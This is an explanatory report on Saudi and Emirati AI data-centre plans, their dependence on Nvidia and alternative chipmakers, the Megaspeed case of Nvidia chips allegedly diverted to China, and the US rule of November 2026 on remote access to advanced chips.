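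Nexithon Technologies interpreted this as a bet that grid connections will become scarcer than chips. Another, simpler reason to start with the grid is that Humain can build a substation without an American chip licence and use it with any company's chips. A data centre cannot run without power, so the grid loan is a fairly safe investment even if Washington or Nvidia delays the chips.

The loans also show that funding is far behind the plans. In January 2026 Humain and Infra agreed a non-binding framework for up to $1.2 billion to support 250 MW of data centres. The November loan agreements use more than half of that sum but finance chips for only a tenth of the capacity.

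Humain is also seeking private money. Amin wants to list its shares in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029, and Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that the company hoped to raise a $2.5 billion fund for data centres. Kurt Davis Jr of the advisory firm Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that the PIF had said explicitly that its companies must draw less money from the state. He said a listing would provide permanent capital and make borrowing cheaper, but investors would be buying into a company still in the middle of construction, with most of its spending to come.

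State spending cuts do not appear to have reduced Humain's targets. The published figure for 2030 rose between September and November, and Humain told Bloomberg that the war with Iran had not delayed its timetable. Aramco and Infra are now sharing the cost with the PIF, and private investors are supposed to follow. Humain can keep its targets before it has secured the money to meet them, but if private money doesn't come, it will have to build more slowly or ask the state to pay instead.

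### How the Saudi position differs from the Emirati one

#### Export licences

No company in Saudi Arabia has an exemption like the one the UAE's listed buyers received in July 2026. SpaceDaily reported that the US and Saudi governments signed a "strategic artificial intelligence partnership" in November 2025, but it did not remove the licence requirement for chips. The requirement could affect where American companies build, since Amazon and xAI could send the same chips to Abu Dhabi without waiting for a licence.

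One advantage Humain has over G42 is that it does not have to become an American company by April 2027. G42's executives have held preliminary talks about selling a majority stake to US companies, according to a Bloomberg report that Hancock cited. Soliman told Hancock that Humain was seeking outside investors partly to prepare for "a G42-style arrangement with Washington".

So far, however, Humain's main new shareholder is Aramco, which brings plenty of money but no American ownership. A New York listing would do more to reassure Washington, because the company would have to publish audited accounts. But a listing in 2029 would come too late to help with a chip plan due to finish in 2028.

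#### American operators

In Saudi Arabia, American companies have been negotiating their share of the compute one project at a time, without a general reservation like the one for the Abu Dhabi campus. Their share could still be large. The unnamed American customer would take 60% of the capacity in the October programme, and the AWS and xAI projects would both be much bigger than anything Humain now runs for itself.

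AWS is also about to open a separate cloud region, a group of data centres for general cloud services, in the kingdom. *Саудовскую Аравию превращают в крупный ИИ-хаб* (ServerNews, 2026) put the investment at $5.3 billion and the opening in December 2026. In late August, *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) also described the region as ready to launch that year.

Humain has kept more freedom to run its own cloud and choose its customers, as its deal with Nebius shows. Its arrangement is closer than Abu Dhabi's to the sovereign AI that Huang had been selling. It also gives American officials more to check, since they can't assume that a US company controls the computers.

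#### Chinese technology companies

Unlike G42, Saudi Arabia has not cut its Chinese ties. Dent wrote for The Washington Institute that the kingdom wants control over every layer of its AI technology, and that working with both American and Chinese companies keeps its options open.

Her warning about Chinese partnerships concerns the kingdom as a whole and isn't evidence that Humain has given a Chinese company access to its Nvidia chips. But the state owns Humain through both of its shareholders, so American officials may find it hard to judge the company separately from the government's other partnerships.

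### Saudi reactions to the turmoil at Nvidia

Neither the Saudi government nor Humain appears to have commented publicly on Huang's resignation or return. The only prominent Saudi to defend him was Prince Khaled bin Alwaleed, a private investor. The response was muted given how visibly Huang had supported the Saudi programme. In November 2025 he attended a White House dinner for the crown prince, and the next day he spoke about Humain on Nvidia's earnings call.

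Saudi Arabia had less money at risk than the UAE because it had no 200 MW data centre waiting for chips, but its plans depended more on US licensing and Nvidia's goodwill. Humain still needed a US licence to import any chips beyond the 35,000 already authorised, so a more cautious Commerce Department could have held it back sooner than G42, which was exempt until April. In late October, Humain and Nvidia had also yet to reach final agreements for the 21,000 Vera Rubin chips, so Humain had good reason not to comment on the scandal until they did.

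## Whether Gulf buyers could replace Nvidia

Humain and G42 were both buying from Nvidia's competitors well before Huang resigned, so they could replace some of Nvidia's chips, though with drawbacks. But nearly all the alternatives come from other American companies, and buying from them also requires the US government's permission.

### Contracts with other chipmakers

Humain's largest alternative is AMD, whose GPUs compete most directly with Nvidia's. Their $10 billion collaboration of May 2025 has become a joint venture that also includes the networking company Cisco. Cisco (2026) announced on 31 August that a system using AMD's MI355X chips was serving customers in Saudi Arabia, and that the partners planned up to 250 MW more from 2027. The venture's target is up to 1 GW by 2030, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026). The next phase will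 use AMD's newer MI400 series and should start opening in the second half of 2027, according to 李's Chinese report *AMD、思科联手沙特HUMAIN*. The partners do not appear to have published the size of the system already running.

Qualcomm, better known for phone chips, has also sold to Humain. Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, told Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) that Humain was the company's first data-centre customer. In October 2025 the two companies announced a target of 200 MW of Qualcomm systems, starting in 2026. The systems are for running finished models (inference), not training new ones. Adobe is due to be the first international customer to use them at Humain, according to الاقتصادية's *كوالكوم" تطرح 6G بالسعودية في 2029.. و"أدوبي" أول عميل دولي لـ"هيوماين* (2026). The product is still very new, and on 17 November 2026 Qualcomm announced that selected customers could evaluate its AI200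 system through Cirrascale, an American cloud company.

In the UAE the main alternative is Cerebras, a Californian company that makes each processor from an entire silicon wafer. G42 was its biggest customer and once owned about 1% of it. By December 2025 Cerebras no longer listed G42 as an investor, but it still planned to install up to 40 MW in Abu Dhabi, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025). UAE Perspectives' *Cerebras* (2026), a promotional article, places the 40 MW on the Abu Dhabi campus and mentions $1.4 billion in long-term purchase agreements.

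Cerebras depends on the UAE far more than the reverse. Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* found that 86% of Cerebras's 2025 revenue came from G42 and Abu Dhabi's AI university. Sacra's *OpenAI's side chip* estimates that revenue at $510 million, so the two customers spent about $440 million. This is less than 6% of what Epoch AI expects the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE to cost. Some of the machines are also outside the Gulf. G42 put its first large Cerebras systems in the United States, and Ghosh's *India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants* (June 2026) described G42's agreement to install another in India.

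Saudi Arabia also committed $1.5 billion to Groq, an American maker of inference chips, in February 2025. According to Sacra, Nvidia "effectively acquired" Groq for $20 billion that December. Nvidia can therefore gain control of a supplier that a Gulf buyer chose as an alternative to it.

| Supplier | Gulf customer | Planned size | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | Humain | Up to 250 MW more from 2027; up to 1 GW by 2030 | First system running, size unpublished |
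| Qualcomm | Humain | 200 MW, starting in 2026 | Adobe named as a customer; installed capacity unpublished |
| Cerebras | G42 and the Abu Dhabi AI university | Up to 40 MW in Abu Dhabi | Large sales, partly for sites abroad |
| Amazon | Its own "AI Zone" in Riyadh | Part of up to 150,000 chips | No delivery announced |
| Groq | Saudi Arabia | $1.5 billion | Groq's technology now under Nvidia's control |

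### Nvidia's share of the plans

Nvidia is the only chip supplier named for Stargate UAE. In Saudi Arabia, Nvidia's share depends mainly on how much of the 1 GW of AMD capacity Humain builds and which of Humain's two reported targets for 2030 is right. The estimates below assign Nvidia all capacity not attributed to AMD, Qualcomm or Cerebras. They are upper limits because some of that capacity will use Amazon's own chips.

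| Plan | Total | AMD, Qualcomm and Cerebras | Left for Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE plus Cerebras's 40 MW | 1.04 GW | 0.04 GW | 96% |
| Humain at 1.9 GW, AMD reaches 1 GW | 1.9 GW | 1.2 GW | 37% |
| Humain at 1.9 GW, AMD stops at 250 MW | 1.9 GW | 0.45 GW | 76% |
| Humain at 3 GW, AMD reaches 1 GW | 3 GW | 1.2 GW | 60% |
| Humain at 3 GW, AMD stops at 250 MW | 3 GW | 0.45 GW | 85% |

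Nvidia's share across the two countries is an estimated 58% to 88%. The upper half of that range seems more likely, because AMD's 1 GW is a maximum and most of it has no published construction schedule. The estimate excludes the other 4 GW of the Abu Dhabi campus, which has no announced chip supplier and is therefore the UAE's best opportunity to buy from a company other than Nvidia.

### What makes switching costly

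#### Software

Programmers control Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a software platform that Nvidia has developed for about two decades. AMD's counterpart, ROCm, is open source, which 李 describes as a selling point of the Saudi project. Common AI frameworks such as PyTorch work with both, so moving an ordinary model to AMD may take little effort. But the leading AI companies also write code tuned to a particular chip, and they would have to rewrite and test much of it to switch.

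Whether a Gulf company's customers would notice a switch from Nvidia chips depends on what they are buying. A ministry that uses a chatbot has no reason to care which chip produces the answers. A start-up that rents the chips themselves runs its own software on them, and may prefer to pay more for Nvidia's than spend months adapting that software. Humain rents out its AMD chips this way, so it needs customers willing to use ROCm, AMD's software for programming them.

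#### Racks and networks

A data centre's cooling and wiring have to suit the computers inside. Nvidia's GB300 rack links 72 chips so closely that they can work on one model almost as a single machine. It draws about 135 kW and uses only liquid cooling. A Cerebras rack holds two systems, draws up to 55 kW and uses both water and air cooling, according to Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026). Khazna could not install Cerebras racks in halls designed for the GB300 without altering the cooling and wiring, although it could design a later building for them.

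The two machines also have different strengths. To answer a question, a model first reads the whole prompt, which takes a lot of calculation, and then writes the answer one word or part of a word at a time. For each piece it writes, it has to reread its parameters (the numbers it stores), so the speed of the memory matters most at this stage. One Cerebras system reads its memory about 36 times as fast as a whole GB300 rack but has only 44 gigabytes of it, against the rack's 20,000. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fit easily in one rack but would need at least 23 Cerebras systems to hold it in on-chip memory.

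That is why Cerebras and Nvidia announced a combined design on 1 December 2026, in which Nvidia's GB300 racks process the prompt and Cerebras systems generate the answer. AMD had already formed its own partnership to divide the work. *Nvidia paid $20 billion for SRAM decode* (Amir, 2026) contrasted that partnership with Nvidia's more expensive route. G42 could therefore pair its Cerebras systems with Nvidia's or AMD's GPUs, but it would still need GPUs.

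#### Tenants

A Gulf data-centre owner that leases to AI companies needs its tenants' agreement to change chips. The partners in Stargate UAE announced it as a cluster of Nvidia GB300s, and OpenAI would have to agree to anything else. OpenAI is more flexible than most tenants because it has a supply deal with Cerebras and agreed in October 2025 to deploy up to 6 GW of AMD's chips. xAI, Humain's partner for a data centre of at least 500 MW, has built its largest American sites around Nvidia and would probably be harder to persuade.

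#### Supply

OpenAI's deal with AMD also shows the problem with supply, because it covers 6 GW, six times what AMD has planned with Humain. Microsoft chose AMD for large clusters in July 2026 (Morgan, 2026, *Microsoft Taps AMD For At Scale AI CPU And GPU Clusters*). Amazon has committed up to $60 billion to Qualcomm's hardware through 2036 (Lilly, 2026, *Qualcomm Strikes Major Amazon AWS Deal For Custom AI Data Center Chips*). A Gulf buyer that switched from Nvidia would still have to wait behind some of the richest companies in the world. Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras also all rely on TSMC in Taiwan to make their chips, so a shortage there could affect all three.

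Switching is therefore cheapest before a data center is designed. It would make little sense for the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi, where the halls are already finished.

### A different supplier under the same export rules

Buying from another American supplier protects a Gulf buyer from some of Nvidia's problems, such as a distracted board, a late product or a decision to serve American customers first. It offers very little protection from US export restrictions, because the licence requirement covers chips by performance, whoever makes them. AMD's specification for the MI355X lists about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 40,000, far above the threshold for the strictest controls.

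AMD's Saudi expansion will run into this limit. If AMD's chips need about as much power as Humain plans for Nvidia's Vera Rubin, 250 MW would power roughly 75,000 of them. That is well beyond Humain's existing authorisation, so Humain will need permission for many more chips for the AMD project, as it will for Nvidia's.

The UAE's position is easier for now because G42's exemption covers AMD and other suppliers as well as Nvidia, ServerNews reported. If the exemption ends in April 2027, G42 will lose it for all those suppliers. Changing suppliers also does not remove Washington's doubts about the buyer. Cerebras, for example, had to delay its stock-market listing while American regulators examined its links with G42.

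A second American supplier would help Gulf buyers with US restrictions only if the investigations led to penalties or extra conditions for Nvidia alone. AMD could then go on shipping under its own licences, which is a good reason for Humain to keep both suppliers. Having both would not help if Congress or BIS tightened the rules for the whole Gulf.

### The Chinese option

Only a supplier outside the American system could free the Gulf from US licensing, and Huawei is the most plausible one. ServerNews noted that Huawei had offered the UAE its AI chips while doubts about American supplies persisted, and Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that the company was offering chips in the low thousands.

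Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. SemiAnalysis calculated in April 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix system, with 384 Ascend 910C chips, had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack but used nearly four times the electricity. The extra electricity use matters less in the Gulf than almost anywhere else, because power is cheap there. But customers would have to move their software from Nvidia's CUDA platform to Huawei's.

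Huawei's limited production is the bigger obstacle. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, most or all of them for China. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main chip, the 910C, in 2026. Each 910C has roughly a third of a GB300's performance in 16-bit arithmetic, so the full 600,000 would equal about 190,000 GB300s. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE needs about 103,000 GB300s, so Huawei would have to send more than half of its planned 910C production for the year to one customer in Abu Dhabi while Chinese companies went short.

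Buying from Huawei could also lose the Gulf its access to American chips. In May 2025, BIS warned companies that Huawei had probably made its Ascend chips in breach of US export rules, so anyone who used them might be breaking those rules too. G42 would be taking this risk while asking BIS to renew its exemption, after giving up Chinese hardware to win American trust. Saudi Arabia has kept its Chinese partnerships and could more easily try Huawei's chips, but a large order would give US officials an obvious reason to refuse Humain's next licence.

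Huawei is more useful to the Gulf as a bargaining threat than as a supplier. The threat becomes more credible if Washington blocks chip sales to the Gulf, because a state that expected no more American chips would risk little by buying Chinese ones, even if it could get only a few. Ortutay and Huamani (2026), in *Fallout from the Nvidia scandal may dampen the exuberance*, noted that stronger export controls after the scandal could benefit Huawei.

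### Rival chipmakers in November 2026

AMD, Broadcom and Intel shares rose on 12 November as Nvidia's fell. Chester Spatt, a finance professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortutay and Huamani that buyers could become "much more reluctant to concentrate their purchases with a single source". Bret Greenstein of the consultancy West Monroe thought Nvidia's near-monopoly could become "a horse race again". The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reported that smaller rivals had been winning over customers before the resignation, and predicted that the resignation would reinforce the trend.

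Chinese commentators were at least as enthusiastic. Experts interviewed by the state-run Global Times compared the coming competition to China's Warring States period and expected some chipmakers to enter more customers' supply chains (Chen and Yin (2026), *After Jensen Huang's resignation, global chip sector may enter a new period*). Shares in Chinese chipmakers rose too. But Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Ortutay and Huamani that China's own AI developers still depended heavily on Nvidia's ecosystem, which weakens Huawei's case to Saudi buyers.

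These were mostly predictions by people who did not sell chips. Qualcomm, which does, sought business in Saudi Arabia. On 17 November its general manager there told الاقتصادية that it had officially opened a Riyadh office and entered a new phase in the Saudi market. The plan almost certainly predates the scandal, since a company doesn't set up an office in five days.

No Gulf buyer is known to have moved an order from Nvidia to a competitor between Huang's resignation and 6 December. This is weak evidence of what they would have done if he had stayed away, because his eleven-day absence was too short to redesign a data centre or negotiate a replacement contract. Humain's order for 70 MW of Vera Rubin systems would have been the easiest to move, because it still lacked final agreements in October. By 6 December neither Humain nor AMD had announced a switch, and Cerebras, the UAE's main alternative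 supplier, had just signed a multiyear partnership with Nvidia.

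## Megaspeed and the supply of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies

Jensen Huang's affair became a national security concern because Alice Huang had led Megaspeed, a company that bought Nvidia chips and rented out their computing power. US officials had suspected since 2024 that some of those chips were going to China. According to the transcript published by Hendrix, Tim Scott told Jensen Huang at the Senate hearing that his moral failings were his own, but that whether he had jeopardised national security was the Senate's concern.

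Megaspeed is suspected of physically diverting chips to China, which was illegal. A separate suspicion is that it kept chips in countries such as Malaysia and let Chinese companies use them over the internet. Whether that was legal before November 2026 is disputed.

### What Megaspeed ordered, and for whom

Reuters reviewed internal records of Megaspeed deals from 2024 and 2025 totalling about $13.3 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). The total is much more than Megaspeed spent on chips because it includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions. Reuters could not establish which deals went through, who used all the equipment, or whether anyone obtained the US licences that some deals may have required.

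The main hardware orders total about $2.4 billion. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, placed them with Aivres, a Californian supplier with ownership links to the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. The chip counts below assume eight chips in each H100 or H200 server and 72 in each GB300 rack.

| Equipment ordered | Recorded value | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 249 GB300 racks | $804 million | 17,900 |
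| 3,450 H100 servers | $843 million | 27,600 |
| 3,066 H200 servers | $746 million | 24,500 |

If Aivres delivered everything, Megaspeed received about 70,000 chips. Their total processing performance was about 90% of what Washington authorised for G42 in November 2025. G42 had given up its Chinese suppliers to get that authorisation. Megaspeed could order its chips without a licence, because the 2023 requirement did not cover buyers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand or Indonesia unless their parent company was headquartered in China or another embargoed country.

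Megaspeed planned to put the machines in several parts of South-East Asia. In May 2025 it recorded an agreement for 96 MW of data-centre capacity in Malaysia, and in August a proposed deal for another 100 MW. Together the two would have almost as much capacity as the first phase of Stargate UAE. Its Thai unit was preparing to install 85 racks of Nvidia's GB200 servers in Bangkok, and it also had a project in Indonesia.

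Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba, appears repeatedly in the records as a customer. Megaspeed seems to have bought many of its machines specifically for Apex, since quantities in Apex's agreements match Speedmatrix's orders. Under one agreement, Apex was to receive 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity by the end of February 2026 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). A GB300 rack does 180 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, so the 249 racks that Speedmatrix ordered would provide exactly this capacity. Another Apex agreement covered 2,248 computing modules, the same as the number of H200 servers in one of Speedmatrix's orders.

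Apex's refundable deposits averaged about $3.45 million per system, slightly more than the $3.2 million that Speedmatrix recorded for each GB300 rack. Alibaba's subsidiary may therefore have been financing the machines as well as renting them.

### Was the rental legal?

If the machines stayed in South-East Asia, Megaspeed may have been acting legally. US export rules mainly controlled where a chip went and which company received it, and did much less to restrict who used it remotely. In *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, McQue (2026) called this a loophole that let Chinese companies use advanced chips they could not buy.

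BIS limited the loophole in May 2025, when it warned that a provider might still need a licence if it knew that a Chinese customer was training AI models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Selling the chips to a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary would have required a licence, while renting it computing power generally did not. Apex's deposits make the arrangement harder to classify, because a customer that puts up the full price of the machines in advance resembles a buyer as well as a tenant.

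Who controlled Megaspeed also matters, because the company would have needed licences for its own purchases if its real headquarters were in China. Singapore's government has said that Alice Huang was chief executive, chairwoman and one of the company's key controllers. According to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), Singapore police warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. They did not find enough evidence that she had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but the government has barred her from returning to Singapore. Investigations into Megaspeed and six other people continue. Singapore says its investigation of her had nothing to do with espionage (Greenwood and Cameron, *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*, 2026).

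### The evidence of diversion

In late November 2026 Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Nvidia's Blackwell systems in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. One of them, Shuoyao, had offered equipment there as security for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). The site's equipment included a GB300 rack, identified by a serial number in Chinese regulatory filings, according to *Технологія Nvidia Blackwell, що використовується на китайському майданчику, пов'язана з Еліс Хуан* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of the report. Shipping these products to China without a US licence has always been illegal.

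The filings are good evidence that a restricted rack reached China, but they do not show that Megaspeed sent it. Bloomberg traced the rack to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte, not to Aivres. Shuoyao described its ties with Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation" (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*).

American prosecutors made a more direct connection on 8 December, when they charged Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman, with conspiring to divert Nvidia technology to China, including "on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers" (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). They allege that he financed server purchases and coordinated the servers' shipment to China. Attorney General Todd Blanche said that Shao had used his own companies to conceal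 who the orders were for (Scribner, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, 2026).

Two other defendants, a co-founder and a former sales manager of the Californian server maker Super Micro, had faced charges since March. The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) put the value of the servers in the whole alleged scheme, not just Megaspeed's share, at more than $2.5 billion. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the Justice Department describes Shao and the former sales manager as fugitives. A former Super Micro contractor, charged in the original case, pleaded guilty in October.

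Prosecutors did not charge Megaspeed, Super Micro, Nvidia, Alice Huang or Jensen Huang. They refer to an unnamed owner of Megaspeed, whom a person familiar with the matter identified to Reuters as Alice Huang. They also say one message between the defendants linked to a 2025 New York Times report about her ties to Jensen Huang. The message suggests the defendants knew of those ties, but it is not evidence that Jensen Huang knew of the defendants.

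Megaspeed did not immediately comment on the indictment. In November it had said that it conducted "legitimate and lawful business" and had systems for complying with US export controls, and that Alice Huang had left in August 2025. Super Micro blamed "three rogue individuals" and said it had blocked Megaspeed from its business since February 2025.

### What Huang conceded about smuggling

In May 2025, Huang said he saw no evidence of diversion and argued that Nvidia's newest systems were too big to smuggle. A GB300 rack is about two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, but the Shanghai filings suggest that its size did not prevent smuggling.

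In his House interview on 1 December 2026, Huang said he had seen reports of chip smuggling and did not deny that it had happened. He also declined to stand by his earlier denials, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Jensen Huang Admits Selling AI Chips to China Under Oath* (Tangermann, 2026). Huang conceded that other people had smuggled chips. The article's headline goes well beyond that testimony, as does its opening claim that he admitted Nvidia itself had smuggled them.

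Two days later, he went a little further in the Senate and acknowledged the smuggling outright, but he also told Congress that he had seen no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed. Within a week, prosecutors alleged that Megaspeed had diverted chips.

According to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026), Huang's defence is that Nvidia did not know. But Nvidia did know that the government was suspicious. In May 2025, Commerce asked the company for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. That same month, Huang publicly said he saw no evidence of diversion. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. Huang's statement may have been true, since a supplier can reasonably stop selling to a customer before it has proof of wrongdoing, but it gave the public no indication that investigators were asking about one of Nvidia's large customers.

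When the Megaspeed records came out, Nvidia replied that its "policy is to comply" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*). It has since said that it is cooperating with the government. In early December, it told the SEC that its quarterly filing would be late because it was examining possible export control violations and reviewing its disclosures after the hearings. This is more cautious than Huang's assurance to the Senate that the company had complied.

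### Did the Commerce Department act too slowly?

The U.S. Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 its agents inspected the company with Singaporean officials and interviewed Alice Huang, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reported that Commerce had paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request.

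Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection but only 17 days after the New York Times report about Huang. Suppliers now need a US licence to sell Megaspeed advanced chips and other controlled American technology. The department also listed six entities, including Apex and Speedmatrix, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

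Senator Maria Cantwell challenged the Commerce Department's handling of restrictions on Megaspeed, and the advocacy group Public Citizen accused the department, led by Howard Lutnick, of mishandling the case. Gioino reported that a Republican senator has also demanded the department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what the company was told and when. In their joint statement, the two departments defended their record by pointing to 17 defendants charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

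The critics of the delay have the stronger case, unless the Justice Department had a reason for secrecy that it has not disclosed. A public sanction can alert the suspects in a criminal investigation, but Megaspeed had known about this one since agents visited its premises. Commerce also didn't need to prove a crime to add Megaspeed to the Entity List, only to find a risk of diversion. The delay may have mattered, because Speedmatrix recorded its order for 249 GB300 racks in July 2025, a month after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. Nvidia's own list did not have the force of law, but an Entity List entry would have made it illegal for Aivres to fill that order without a licence.

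### How a Gulf data centre compares

Like Megaspeed, G42 and Humain buy thousands of American chips and rent out computing power, and they may not always know who is behind a customer. A Chinese group could approach them through a Singapore subsidiary, as Alibaba did with Megaspeed. This risk is greater for Humain than for Stargate UAE, because Humain chooses its own cloud customers.

The biggest difference from Megaspeed is that US officials could examine G42 and Humain, and set conditions, before approving their chips. Both companies are also backed by governments, which would risk far more than one company's business if they let chips go to China. But G42's licence exemption of July 2026 has made its position more like Megaspeed's.

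The news reports and official statements on the Megaspeed case describe no diversion through the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Scott named Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand as places where Chinese developers reportedly used American chips remotely. In a separate smuggling case, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged route through Thailand.

In January 2025 an unnamed source told Reuters that organised smuggling of AI chips to China had been traced to countries including Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE. One anonymous remark is thin evidence, but the lack of a documented case since then is not very reassuring, because the Gulf had few advanced chips to divert until 2026.

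## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to AI chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could often rent them in another country. Records that Reuters reviewed suggest that an Alibaba subsidiary was doing this through Megaspeed. On 16 November, four days after Nvidia announced Jensen Huang's resignation, the US government released a rule that requires a licence for large arrangements of this kind. It took effect on 19 November.

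The rule also extends chip licensing to five more countries, tightens the checks on factories that make chips for other companies, and repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) contains the text of the rule and calls AI "Super Intelligence" or "SI", in line with an executive order.

### Why renting chips did not need a licence

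US export law covers the movement of goods, software and technology. A customer who rents computing power sends data to a data centre and receives the results, while the chips stay where they are. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity in this way was not subject to its export regulations. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Remote use therefore stayed largely outside the chip controls that began in 2022.

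For a year, it was unclear whether a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary could buy the chips outright without a licence. BIS had required licences for such sales since November 2023, but the AI Diffusion Rule moved that requirement to another part of the regulations. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, companies asked whether the older requirement still applied, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explained. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, wherever the subsidiary was located, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

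That guidance settled the question of purchases but not of rentals. The November rule deals with rentals indirectly, by controlling the chips a data centre needs to offer rentals. Wiley concluded that the rule considerably narrows the 2009 position but does not entirely overturn it.

### The new licence requirement

The main provision, a new section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a licence for anyone who exports an advanced AI chip, sends it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country, if they know it will go into a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of arms-embargoed countries that includes China.

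The rule depends on the customer's nationality, so it covers a data centre in Malaysia or Germany just as it covers one in China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described it as restricting data centres in embargoed countries, but a rule limited to those countries would do little about Megaspeed. The rule does not appear to cover a data centre in Virginia, because selling a chip to an American data centre is not an export. A Chinese company may therefore still be able to rent access to chips in the United States without its supplier needing the licence now required abroad.

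The requirement covers the chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. US export rules often exempt a foreign-made product that contains only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster noted that this exemption does not apply here. For example, a supplier in Taiwan cannot avoid the rule by building American chips into a mostly Taiwanese server.

#### What a supplier has to know

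In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a deliberate failure to ask. If a server maker's customer has only one large tenant and a Chinese group owns that tenant, the server maker cannot avoid the requirement by never asking about the tenant. But a supplier that investigated properly and had no reason to doubt the false answers it received would not have the knowledge that triggers the requirement.

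BIS expects exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence", including checks for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. The rule also covers indirect access to computing power, so a data centre that rents its machines to a reseller has to find out who the reseller's customers are.

#### When the customer changes later

A supplier can judge only what it knows at the time of the sale, so the rule makes the data centre responsible for what happens afterwards.

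Suppose a Thai company buys 2,000 H100s for local customers and a year later wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. It would need a licence first, even though the chips don't move, because US export law treats a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer. The requirement applies even if the Thai company bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with the original exporter.

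#### How BIS will judge applications

BIS will review applications case by case. That is milder than its 2023 policy on direct sales of advanced chips to China, under which it refused applications by default. Officials can therefore approve some Chinese rentals, attach conditions to others, and change their approach without rewriting the rule.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that "our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale" to China. The policy is less strict than his statement suggests, because the rule requires permission for large rentals instead of banning them, and the government had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to some Chinese customers earlier in 2026.

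### How many chips reach the threshold

The licence requirement applies when a data centre provides more than 12,000,000 of "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, is the measure BIS already uses for single chips. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of many chips.

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold of 12,000,000. A GB300 has a TPP of about 60,000, so 200 are enough.

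| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 2,400 | 300 eight-chip servers |
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 | 95 eight-chip servers |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 | Just under three 72-chip racks |

In November 2025, the US government authorised 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain. A company with that many could reach the threshold of 200 by renting about 0.6% of them to a Chinese customer.

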